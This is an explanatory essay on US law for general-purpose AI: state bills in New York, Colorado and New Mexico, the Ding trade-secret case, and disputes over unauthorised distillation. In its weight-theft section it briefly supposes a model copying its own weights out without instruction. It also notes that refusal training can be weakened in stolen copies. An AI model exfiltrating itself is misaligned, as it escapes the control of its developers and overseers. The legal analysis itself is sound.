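# Legal questions that general-purpose AI brings to the fore, and the expertise needed to oversee them

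## Task-specific and general-purpose AI, and the legal questions each raises

American lawmakers wrote their first laws on artificial intelligence (AI) for task-specific software that helps decide whom to interview, lend to or accept as a tenant. The main worries were that it would discriminate and that the people affected would never learn that it had played a part in the decision. General-purpose AI consists of models that developers train on broad data without one intended use and that people can adapt to many tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. Because these models write text, make images and imitate voices, they have raised legal questions that hiring software seldom or never did. Someone may steal the model. Authors want to know whether developers trained it on their books. It may produce a false accusation against a real person, a copy of that person's voice,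 or instructions that help to build a weapon.

Most of these questions belong to older fields, such as copyright, defamation and trade-secret law, each with its own specialists. A statistician who can check a hiring tool for bias may know nothing about pathogens.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, separate the two kinds of AI by how developers build them. Many legal definitions instead classify AI by its output, adding "content" to an older list of predictions and recommendations. Other writers use different terms for roughly the same division, such as "predictive" and "generative" AI, or "foundation models".

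### A system built for one task

An employer that receives more résumés than its staff can read might use a vendor to screen them. The vendor first picks an outcome to predict, such as whether a new employee will get a good rating after a year. It then collects records of the employer's past hires. Each résumé becomes a row of input values, such as years of experience and highest degree, and the rating the person received becomes the label. The model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training adjusts them until the model's predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Engineers call this procedure supervised learning. The finished model takes a new résumé and returns a score.

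Testing the screener is fairly simple. The vendor keeps some of the old records out of training, runs the screener on them and counts how often its predictions match the known ratings. As Wang and colleagues point out, evaluators of such a system know what to measure and what range of inputs to expect, and they can repeat one another's tests and compare results.

Statutes usually call whoever makes or substantially modifies a system the developer, and whoever puts it to use the deployer. For a résumé screener, the developer is the vendor and the deployer is the employer. The two often work together, and both know from the start what the system is for, so the harms it could do are known to them or at least foreseeable.

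### A model built for no task in particular

A general-purpose model is first trained on unlabelled data, usually through self-supervised learning, in which it predicts part of the data from the rest. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), the Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model", gives the example of predicting the missing word in "I like ___ sprouts". Other models predict the next word from the ones before it. The original text shows whether the prediction was right, so no one has to annotate it, and developers can train on far more material than people could label. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier task-specific systems trained on thousands or millions of examples, whereas general-purpose models train on billions or trillions of data points, and the large ones use roughly 100 times as much computation.

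Filling gaps in sentences is of little use in itself, but to do it well across all kinds of text, a model has to build an internal representation of language, which is also useful for tasks that nobody trained it to do. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor. Users could give it a new task by describing it in a written instruction, or prompt. Bommasani and colleagues note that its developers had neither trained it to do this nor anticipated that it could.

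Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Someone takes the finished model and trains it further on a smaller set of examples, such as legal contracts or customer complaints. That person need not know how the original developer built the model, and the developer need not know what the fine-tuning is for. By contrast, a vendor that wants a task-specific system to do a new job will more often rebuild it from scratch. Abilities can also be passed on through distillation, in which someone trains a second, usually smaller, model on the outputs of the first so that it acquires similar abilities. Anyone who can put questions to the first model and record its answers can do this.

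Developers release general-purpose models in two main ways. They may keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model as a service, or they may publish the weights for download. Once the weights are published, anyone in any country with suitable hardware can run and fine-tune the model, and the developer has no practical way to take it back.

The simple division between developer and deployer fits general-purpose AI poorly, because one company trains the model, another fine-tunes it, a third builds it into a product and a fourth offers the product to customers. Wang and colleagues see two difficulties for liability. First, courts generally hold people responsible only for harm they could have foreseen, and the maker of a model with thousands of uses can foresee few of them. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that people plan by telephone. Second,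 under product liability law, the supplier of a component is liable only if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier contributed to a defect that arose when another firm built the component into a product. To apply this rule, a court must be able to tell the component from the product, and after fine-tuning it often can't do so without a long and expensive inquiry into who changed what. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that the original developers should escape liability, since there are only a few of them and they decide what to release and on what terms.

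The line between the two kinds of AI is not always clear. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was trained with self-supervision but does not write fluent text. And a general-purpose model can do a task-specific system's job: an employer can paste résumés into a chatbot and ask it to rank them. Wang and colleagues would still class that model as general-purpose, even if it were fine-tuned for hiring, but the concerns about hiring software apply to it too.

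### Why the earlier laws dealt with discrimination, notice and audits

Task-specific systems used in hiring, lending and tenant screening all sort people, so they raise similar risks. If managers gave women lower ratings than their work deserved, a screening system trained on those ratings will tend to reproduce the pattern. An applicant it ranks low may not know that software was involved, and so wouldn't know to ask for a reason or correct a mistake in the file. Lawmakers could therefore write one set of duties for many sectors: avoid discrimination, tell people when software is used, explain its results, and have a person check them.

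New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, concentrates on the last of these. It applies to hiring and promotion tools that generate "a prediction or a classification", according to the city's guide to the law, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. The audit centers on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a screener passes 100 of 400 men (25%) and 45 of 300 women (15%), the ratio for women is 0.6. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

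The law's requirements are modest. Local Law 144 does not itself require an employer to act on a poor ratio, though general anti-discrimination law still applies. The employer, not the vendor that built the tool, must have the audit done. Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller found it "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

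Still, an auditor can calculate an impact ratio for the screener, because it gives every applicant the same kind of output, which the auditor can count. Nobody can calculate an impact ratio for a chatbot apart from a particular use. Evaluators of general-purpose models rely mostly on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions meant to measure broad abilities like reasoning, but Wang and colleagues find the link between benchmark scores and performance in real work "often quite tenuous". The same model may also behave quite differently if its prompt changes or it is fine-tuned. An auditor can instead examine one employer's use of a chatbot to rank its own applicants, with that employer's prompts and applicant pool.

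Colorado went further in 2024 with a single act that covered hiring, lending, housing, insurance, health care and other fields. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the official summary, describes how the act required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. A deployer could show such care by, among other things, completing an impact assessment, reviewing the system every year, notifying consumers, letting them correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, offering an appeal to a human.

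None of this took effect. The act was due to start in February 2026, but the legislature moved the date to 30 June, and the act then met a federal lawsuit and heavy criticism from industry, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives its start date as 1 January 2027, unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave that date on 20 November.

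Colorado's replacement act keeps notice, explanation and human review. After a decision that goes against a consumer, the deployer has 30 days to describe the technology's role in plain language, and the consumer may ask to have the data corrected and the decision reconsidered by a person. Developers must give deployers documentation on intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. But *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the act, does not include the general duty of reasonable care against discrimination or the impact assessments. Colorado has in effect retreated from preventing discriminatory systems to informing people about the decisions that affect them, leaving discrimination to older civil-rights law.

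The original draft of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required developers of general-purpose models to keep a copyright policy and a detailed summary of the content used in training. It would also have required machine-readable marks on synthetic images, audio and text. The summary of the act as passed does not include these duties. The 2026 text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), deals with chatbots mainly through an exemption, which covers a tool that converses in natural language if no one markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid such use. If an employer sets up the same model to rank applicants, the law applies. This is a sensible way to regulate decisions, but it does not address copyright or synthetic media. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making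 Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes a separate chatbot safety law, also passed in 2026, with rules on minors, self-harm and disclosure that the user is talking to a machine.

### Which questions are newly salient

"Newly salient" here describes a legal question that general-purpose models have made prominent, whether or not the question is new to the law. A question can become prominent in this way for three reasons.

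Some legal questions may hardly have arisen before general-purpose AI, and help with weapons is the clearest case. A résumé screener returns a score, and no one could learn from it how to culture a pathogen. A general-purpose model raises the question because it has been trained on large parts of the scientific literature and can collect scattered facts, explain them and answer follow-up questions. Wang and colleagues write that such models could lower the informational barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

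The theft of model weights may already have been a legal question for task-specific AI, but it mattered little. A thief could have copied the weights of a screening system, and trade-secret law covered such theft. But there was little reason to steal them, because they served one narrow purpose and a competitor could train its own system at moderate cost. The weights of a leading general-purpose model, however, come from a training run that few organisations can afford. Whoever holds the files can run the model on other machines and fine-tune it for other purposes, without the original data or the developer's consent.

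A legal question can also change form, as the disclosure of training data has. The vendor of a hiring screener can name the personnel records it used and the factors it drew from them, and a rejected applicant can make some sense of the answer. Web-scale data is hard to describe this way because it comes from enormous numbers of pages by people who have no dealings with the developer, and the model has no short list of chosen factors. Wang and colleagues therefore criticize New Mexico's HB 60, a 2025 bill, for requiring disclosure of dataset owners and "factors in the data" for both kinds of AI. The people who want the information have changed too, since a novelist may want to know what is in the training data without ever having used the model.

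Most of the remaining legal questions arise from the content that general-purpose models generate. Task-specific AI raised copyright disputes only over whether training on protected works infringed, because an output such as a score does not reproduce a work. A model that produces text and pictures can output something close to a protected work, which engages the author's exclusive right to reproduce it. Such a model can also generate a false quotation and attribute it to a real person, or clone a voice for use in robocalls. Plaintiffs have already sued over allegedly libelous output from general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it was still an open question whether and when a developer is liable for content that its model generates at a user's request.

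## How New York and New Mexico bills define the AI they cover

Bills on AI usually define "artificial intelligence", but their duties often apply only to systems covered by a narrower term, such as "frontier model" or "high-risk system". A product can therefore count as AI under a law that requires nothing of the people who make or use it. In New York, the narrower term depends on how much computing went into training the model, while in New Mexico's HB 60 it depends on the decisions people make with the system.

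### New York's first text

The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (the RAISE Act, bill A6453-B) dates from 5 March 2025. It defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This definition is broad enough to include a résumé screener.

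Several steps lie between this definition and any duty. An "artificial intelligence model" is an information system, or part of one, that implements AI and produces outputs from inputs. A "frontier model" is an AI model that meets one of two tests:

- its training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and the computing cost more than $100 million; or
- its developer made it by distillation from a model of that size, at a computing cost of more than $5 million.

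A6453-B imposes duties only on "large developers." A large developer is a person or company that has trained at least one frontier model and has spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models.

The distillation test therefore covers less than it seems to. A start-up that spends $6 million distilling another company's frontier model has made a frontier model, but it has no obligations because it is not a large developer. It would have to make 17 such models at that price to become one. In practice, the test mostly covers the smaller models that the biggest developers derive from their own large ones.

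The cost test makes coverage depend on the price of computing, because the act values the final training run at average US cloud prices on the day training starts. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of just over 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, so A6453-B covers the model. At $1 an hour, the same run costs about $69 million and the act does not cover the model, although it is just as capable.

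### The 2026 rewrite

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Hochul had already agreed on changes with the legislature, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The changes came in S8828, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), which repealed and replaced the whole article. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The rewrite dropped a ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

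S8828 has no separate definition of AI. It defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a system that infers from its input "how to generate outputs". It does not list the kinds of output, so an essay can count as an output without being classed as a prediction. Unlike A6453-B, S8828 also requires a frontier model to be a "foundation model", meaning one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

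S8828 keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds an express rule that fine-tuning and other material modifications count toward it. It drops the $100 million cost test, so the model in the example above would stay covered whatever chips cost. It also drops the distillation test. The text counts the original training run and later work on the same model, but does not mention the computing that went into a separate model that supplied the training examples. A distilled model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations therefore appears to fall outside S8828, even if it performs about as well as the model it learned from.

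S8828 also classifies developers by revenue, whereas A6453-B used spending. Anyone who trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report on each new model, with details such as its release date and intended uses. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarize their risk assessments and file a disclosure statement with the state.

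The two measures can give different results. A laboratory that has spent $1 billion on training and sold almost nothing is a large developer under A6453-B. Under S8828 it has only the lighter duties, and the attorney general could not use the civil penalties section to fine it for neglecting them, because that section applies only to large frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models are not frontier developers.

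### HB 60 and the natural-language exclusion

HB 60, the New Mexico Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), originally defined AI more broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, "including content, decisions, predictions or recommendations". The House Judiciary Committee's later substitute, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), narrowed this to systems based on machine learning but added anything that a developer markets or documents as using AI. In *Fiscal Impact Report*, an analysis for the state's Legislative Finance Committee, Hilla (2025) found that the definition covered both generative and predictive AI. A 2024 New Mexico law on deceptive media in election campaigns instead defines AI as a system that generates synthetic content, which excludes most predictive software.

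HB 60's main duties would have applied only to a "high-risk artificial intelligence system", meaning one that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making it. A consequential decision has a material effect on whether, or on what terms, a New Mexico resident gets enrollment in education, employment, financial services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A score or recommendation is a substantial factor if someone bases the decision even partly on it. The bill closely followed Colorado's 2024 act, as Hilla notes, with duties of reasonable care, impact assessments, notice and appeals. Developers would have had to hand over documentation that included a list of facts about the training data.

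The substitute then takes 17 kinds of technology out of the high-risk category. Most are mundane, such as firewalls, spell checkers and "transcription and transition technology", where the drafters presumably meant translation. The last item is the important one. It excludes technology that communicates with consumers "solely in spoken or written natural language" in order to provide them with information, make referrals or recommendations, and answer questions. Two limits apply, and the technology must satisfy both:

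- it is subject to the deployer's accepted use policy, which the consumer has explicitly accepted and which "may prohibit generation of specific content"; and
- it "is not used to take any autonomous action without consumer intervention".

The word "may" weakens the first limit, since a policy that prohibits nothing would seem to qualify. The second limit matters more now that developers sell models as agents. A chatbot that drafts a loan application could stay within the exclusion, but an agent that submits the application without asking could not. The word "solely" also limits the exclusion, because it leaves out chatbots that answer with pictures as well as natural language.

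The original bill's list of excluded technologies had a similar item, which required a use policy prohibiting discriminatory or harmful content. But any technology on the list lost its exclusion once it made, or was a substantial factor in, a consequential decision. Only systems that did this could be high-risk in the first place, so the list excluded nothing.

In *Bill Analysis*, written for the Legislative Education Study Committee in January, Bedeaux (2025) warned that if a single person used ChatGPT to make a consequential decision, the whole system would apparently become high-risk, creating new duties for both OpenAI and the user. The bill's definition of a deployer also covered anyone who used AI, which could have included students and teachers. A month later, in a second *Bill Analysis* (2025), Bedeaux described the problem as fixed in the substitute bill and wrote that the new exception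 "appears to exempt generative AI systems, e.g. ChatGPT".

That reading is somewhat too broad. The exclusion covers only technology that meets its conditions, and it does not affect a separate section that requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, high-risk or not. Still, the exclusion exempts some uses that the sponsors presumably wanted to cover. For example, a landlord's chatbot might answer questions from prospective tenants and refer some of them to other buildings. Even if the referrals correlated with ethnicity, the landlord could avoid HB 60's main duties by having each prospective tenant accept a use policy first, though general anti-discrimination law would still apply. The committee could have dealt with the students and teachers just by narrowing the definition of a deployer, which it also did.

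### HB 28, and how both bills ended

HB 60 cleared two committees, the second on 25 February 2025, when the Judiciary Committee recommended a substitute version. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, reported that the bill was heading to a House floor vote, but two bill trackers list no such vote. BillTrack50 (2025) gives the committee report as the last action, while FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) adds an indefinite postponement on the same day.

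Representative Christine Chandler, one of HB 60's sponsors, tried again in January 2026 with HB 28, the New Mexico Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act* (2026). It ran to seven pages, against 31 for the substitute. Chandler dropped the high-risk category and with it the list of exclusions, the account of training data and the impact assessments. The definition of AI is almost word for word that of an "artificial intelligence model" in New York's S8828. (The bill also defines "machine learning", a term it never uses again.)

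The remaining rights were much the same as those in Colorado's replacement act: notice, an explanation of an adverse decision, correction of wrong data and an appeal to a human. They would have applied whenever an AI system was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and the notice would have had to identify the system. HB 60 had required human review only where technically feasible. HB 28 also added a requirement that "companion products" disclose that they are AI. These are chat software built to sustain a long-term, emotionally responsive relationship with one user.

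HB 28 had no list of exclusions, so it would have applied to a chatbot used for decisions just as it would to a purpose-built screener. But the limits of its coverage were also less clear. Schrope (2026), writing for the state's licensing department in *Agency Bill Analysis*, noted that search engines and proofreading tools now contain AI, and that a broad reading of "substantial factor" could cover many commonplace operations. A recruiter who looks up an applicant online, for example, may be relying partly on a ranking that AI produced.

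HB 28 made no progress. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act* (2026) records it as "Not Printed" and indefinitely postponed on 21 January 2026, and lists no committee report. Ungovr's *New Mexico* (2026) gives the date it failed as 19 February, when the session adjourned. FastDemocracy seems to date a bill's indefinite postponement to the day of its last action, which would also explain why it shows HB 60 as postponed on the day a committee recommended it.

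Ungovr counts four AI bills in New Mexico's 2025 and 2026 sessions, all of which failed, including HB 141 on provenance data. Ungovr overlooks the 2024 campaign law when it says the state has no AI-specific law. Chandler has said that AI will remain a priority in future sessions. HB 60 and HB 28 both entered the record in the first days of January, so a successor bill for the 2027 session would most likely appear in January 2027.

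### Four systems under three texts

Suppose an employer hires people in both New York and New Mexico. It could buy a résumé screener that a vendor built from scratch on 20,000 old personnel records. Training the screener might take around 10^10 operations, which is 16 powers of ten below New York's threshold. The employer could instead paste the résumés into a general-purpose model and ask for a ranking. Suppose this model took 2 × 10^26 operations and $280 million to train, and its developer has $2 billion in yearly revenue and runs a public chatbot on it. Suppose also that a second developer of the same size publishes the weights of a similar model for download.

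| System | A6453-B (2025) | S8828 (2026) | HB 60 substitute (not enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screener built from scratch | AI, but not a frontier model; no duties | Not a foundation model; no duties | High-risk; duties for vendor and employer |
| General model prompted to screen résumés | Duties for the model's developer, none for the employer | Same | Probably high-risk; duties for the employer, less clearly for the developer |
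| Public chatbot | Duties for the developer | Same | Main duties do not apply if the exclusion's conditions hold; users must still learn that it is AI |
| Downloadable frontier model | Duties for the original developer, not for people who download it | Same | Not high-risk until someone uses it for a consequential decision |

The New York duties in the second row require the developer to manage the risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. They don't concern hiring, and would be the same even if no employer ever used the model.

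The two New York texts lead to different results if the assumptions change. If the developer's revenue were $200 million, it would remain a large developer under A6453-B but would have only the lighter duties under S8828. If the developer spent $20 million distilling a smaller version, A6453-B would cover that version too, but S8828 probably would not.

The prompted model is the hardest case under HB 60. The employer bases an employment decision partly on the model's ranking, so the system is high-risk unless the natural-language exclusion applies. The substitute defines the "consumer" in that exclusion simply as a resident of New Mexico, so the recruiter may count as one, even though one would expect the term to mean the job applicant, who never talks to the model. The employer could then argue that the model only made recommendations to a consumer in plain language. A court might well reject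 this argument, because it would let an employer escape the bill by replacing its screener with a chatbot. The developer's position is also unclear, since its duty of care covers only "intended and contracted uses", and it may never have intended the model for hiring.

### Whether New York's mismatch mattered

Wang and colleagues cite A6453-B as an example of confused drafting. They write that the bill defines AI by predictions, recommendations and decisions, yet its provisions on the theft of model weights are "clearly aimed at generative systems". They are right about the wording, but it's hard to find a case in which the mismatch would have changed the outcome.

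In A6453-B, the definition of AI serves mainly as a first filter for frontier models. Language models seem to meet it, because they work by predicting the next word and give recommendations whenever users ask for them. A developer who argued that its chatbot was not AI would also be asking a court to exclude the generative models that the act is about, which would leave the act covering almost nothing.

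The filter could also admit too many systems. A résumé screener passes it but fails the frontier test. Only enormous models with one narrow purpose could wrongly pass both. Wang and colleagues mention climate modeling as a harmless use that a compute threshold might cover, and A6453-B would have covered a weather model trained at sufficient scale and cost. S8828 would not, because such a model is not designed for generality of output. The flaw was therefore almost entirely a drafting problem, which the 2026 text fixes.

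The opposite mismatch in HB 60 would have had more effect. The bill defined AI broadly and classed systems as high-risk based on how they were used, which brought general-purpose models under duties written for screening software. The committee's exclusion removed many of those cases, but probably not that of an employer who prompts a chatbot to rank applicants.

Wang and colleagues also object that the amount of computing is a poor measure of danger, since developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less of it. S8828 does not answer this objection, and New York made the problem worse by dropping the distillation test. Wang and colleagues accept technical thresholds as a last resort where the possible harm is severe and plausible, can be traced to the technology, and is impractical to address through rules on use. They put catastrophic misuse of general-purpose AI in that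 class, but want regulators to revisit any such threshold regularly. Under S8828, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will report every year from 2028 and may recommend changes to the law, but only the legislature can change the 10^26 figure, because it is in the statute.

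## What it means to steal a model's weights

The New York State Assembly's bill A6453-B listed "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of model weights among the safety incidents that developers would have to report. It listed unauthorized use of a model separately and defined none of these terms. The terms cover events ranging from an employee copying a file to a model copying itself, and American law treats these events differently. The list does not include distillation, which many companies and officials now call theft.

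### Why a copy is worth stealing

A model with a trillion parameters, each taking up two bytes, is a two-terabyte file. A connection that carries one gigabit per second can move it in about 4.4 hours. Running the model takes more equipment, since just holding it in memory requires 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. That is still a small fraction of what the developer needed for training. The developer has no record of what the thief asks the model.

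A stolen copy of the weights lacks most of the developer's safeguards. The developer uses filters to screen requests and staff to close suspicious accounts, but these protect only its own service. The copy does keep the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, because that training changes the weights, but whoever holds the copy can weaken those refusals with further training.

The developer can't recall the copy either. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted them online. Meta sent copyright notices to websites, but people had already downloaded the files and kept sharing them.

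A credit-scoring model is much easier to copy than a general-purpose model. A simple one with 30 inputs consists of 31 numbers and would fit in an email. But the thief gets only a formula for predicting default among one lender's customers, and it becomes less accurate as those customers and the economy change. A competitor might learn something about the lender's pricing, or a fraudster might learn which answers raise a score. The lender can limit the damage by training a new model, whereas a stolen general-purpose model remains just as useful to the thief after its developer trains a new one.

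### Which law applies to which event

| Event | Does anyone else get the weights? | Main US law | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insider copies the weights | Yes | Trade-secret law; economic-espionage law if a foreign state benefits | Proving the link to the state |
| An outsider breaks in | Yes | Computer-crime and trade-secret law | Attackers whom US courts cannot reach |
| The developer releases them by accident | Yes | Trade-secret law, against people who know of the mistake | Secrecy can end within hours |
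| The model copies itself out | Perhaps | Trade-secret law, against people who exploit the copy | No human thief |
| Someone uses the model without permission | No | Computer-crime law and contract | No secret need have been lost |
| A customer distills the model through a paid service | No | Contract; computer-crime law if the customer evades a ban | Ordinary outputs are neither secret nor clearly anyone's property |
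| The developer publishes the weights | Yes | The terms of the license | Nobody has stolen anything |

Trade-secret law fits weights well as long as the developer keeps them on guarded servers. A trade secret must have economic value because others don't know it, and its owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A company that let every employee and contractor download its weights might lose its claim.

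The main computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), applies more readily to outside intruders than to insiders. It prohibits entering a computer without authorization or exceeding one's authorized access. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, liability depends on whether users could enter the relevant part of the system, whatever their purpose. An engineer whose job includes opening the weights would therefore probably not violate the CFAA by copying them for a competitor, and prosecutors would have to rely on trade-secret law.

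### The Ding case

The best-known American prosecution for stealing AI secrets was of an insider, Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to trial evidence summarized in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to April 2023. During the same period he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

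In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. But on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all the espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The judge found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit. Unlike trade-secret theft, economic espionage requires such a link to a foreign state. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that Ding's alleged ties were to Chinese companies, not to the Chinese government.

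Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

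Although the espionage counts had failed, on 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four entities linked to an investment firm, MiraclePlus, under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. China Money Network describes the law as covering foreign persons who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of these entities' shares or bonds.

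Reuters describes the stolen material as information about the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large models. Securing this kind of know-how is different from securing weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that know-how, unlike weights, generally can't be isolated as one digital object. It is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation. Stolen weights are one finished model, but a thief who has the know-how may be able to build the next one, given enough chips and staff.

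### Releases, escapes and exports

If a developer releases a model's weights by accident, no one has stolen them, at least at first. Federal trade-secret law can still apply to people who use a secret when they know, or should know, that they acquired it by mistake. The developer might be able to use that law against a competitor that downloads the file in the first hour. It would be little help against thousands of strangers, and once the weights are generally known, they are no longer a trade secret.

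If a model copied its own weights to an outside computer without anyone's instruction or help, there might be no one to prosecute. Theft and computer-crime statutes apply to people and companies, and a model is neither. The developer could probably sue a person who found the copy and ran it knowing where it came from. Trade-secret law doesn't address whether the developer would be liable for harm the copy did.

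Copyright does not depend on secrecy, which is presumably why Meta turned to it in 2023, but American copyright protects only works with a human author. People write the training code and choose the data, while an automated procedure sets the weights. A developer might argue that the human choices are enough, but relying on that argument would be unwise. Deliberate publication of the weights raises fewer difficulties, because the developer gives up secrecy and can at most enforce its license terms, such as a ban on commercial use.

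In January 2025 the US Commerce Department took another approach, using export law to require a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule used the same 10^26 threshold as New York and did not cover published weights. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, but on 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

The rule would have helped against theft mainly by letting prosecutors charge a thief who sent such weights to a company in China with exporting them without a license. They would not have had to prove that the thief intended to benefit the Chinese government, the point on which the espionage case against Ding failed.

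### Distillation through a paid service

Distillation trains a second model on the first one's answers and leaves the original weights where they are. The technique is ordinary, and Toner (2026), in Senate testimony, gave the example of Google distilling its Gemini Flash models from its larger ones. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent.

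The current dispute is about distillation without the developer's permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly used services that resell it.

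The accusations grew during the year. On 8 September, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of model distillation in a joint advisory, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Anthropic's report that month attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May through July, and more than 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound".

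#### Is it theft?

Sokhansanj argues that distilling a model is not stealing it, and considers the legal claims a developer might bring. A copyright claim fails because the distiller does not copy the developer's code, and text that a model writes has no human author unless a person contributes enough to it. Patent law is a poor fit because distillation does not by itself copy a patented method. Trade-secret law is more promising, but the distiller generally sees only answers that any customer could get, and those are not secret.

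Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out an opposing theory, in which the secret is everything the model has learned, taken together. The developer spent billions to produce it and chose to make it available only through controlled access. Trade-secret law allows people to buy a product and take it apart, but on this view distillation is different because the developer never sold what the distiller is after.

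The trade-secret theory is weak when a distiller collects only ordinary answers, since the developer sells those answers to the public. It is stronger for hidden material, such as the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which many developers conceal because it makes good training data. Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if distillers could get full nonpublic reasoning, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. Anthropic had already said in February that Moonshot attempted to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. In October it reported that new safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens (small units of text) extracted through its platform by a factor of 10 to 100, according to EconoTimes. Distillers had evidently been getting some of the reasoning, which does not prove they got complete chains of it but does make a trade-secret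 claim stronger than Sokhansanj allowed.

A court might also consider how the distiller gathered the answers. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let a trade-secret claim proceed against a defendant that had allegedly copied much of a database of insurance quotes, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Sokhansanj doubts that this helps AI developers, because the case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. The doubt seems justified. A database contains a limited number of quotes, so enough lookups reproduce it, whereas no number of answers reproduces a model's weights.

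#### Contract and computer crime

Breach of contract is the easiest claim to establish. In *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, Hulse, Newby and colleagues consider it likely that unauthorized distillation breaches the terms of service of the model it draws on. But a contract binds only those who agree to it. If a reseller opened the accounts and passed on the model's answers, the laboratory that trained on them may never have accepted the terms. Even if it did, an American developer would still have to collect damages from a company in China.

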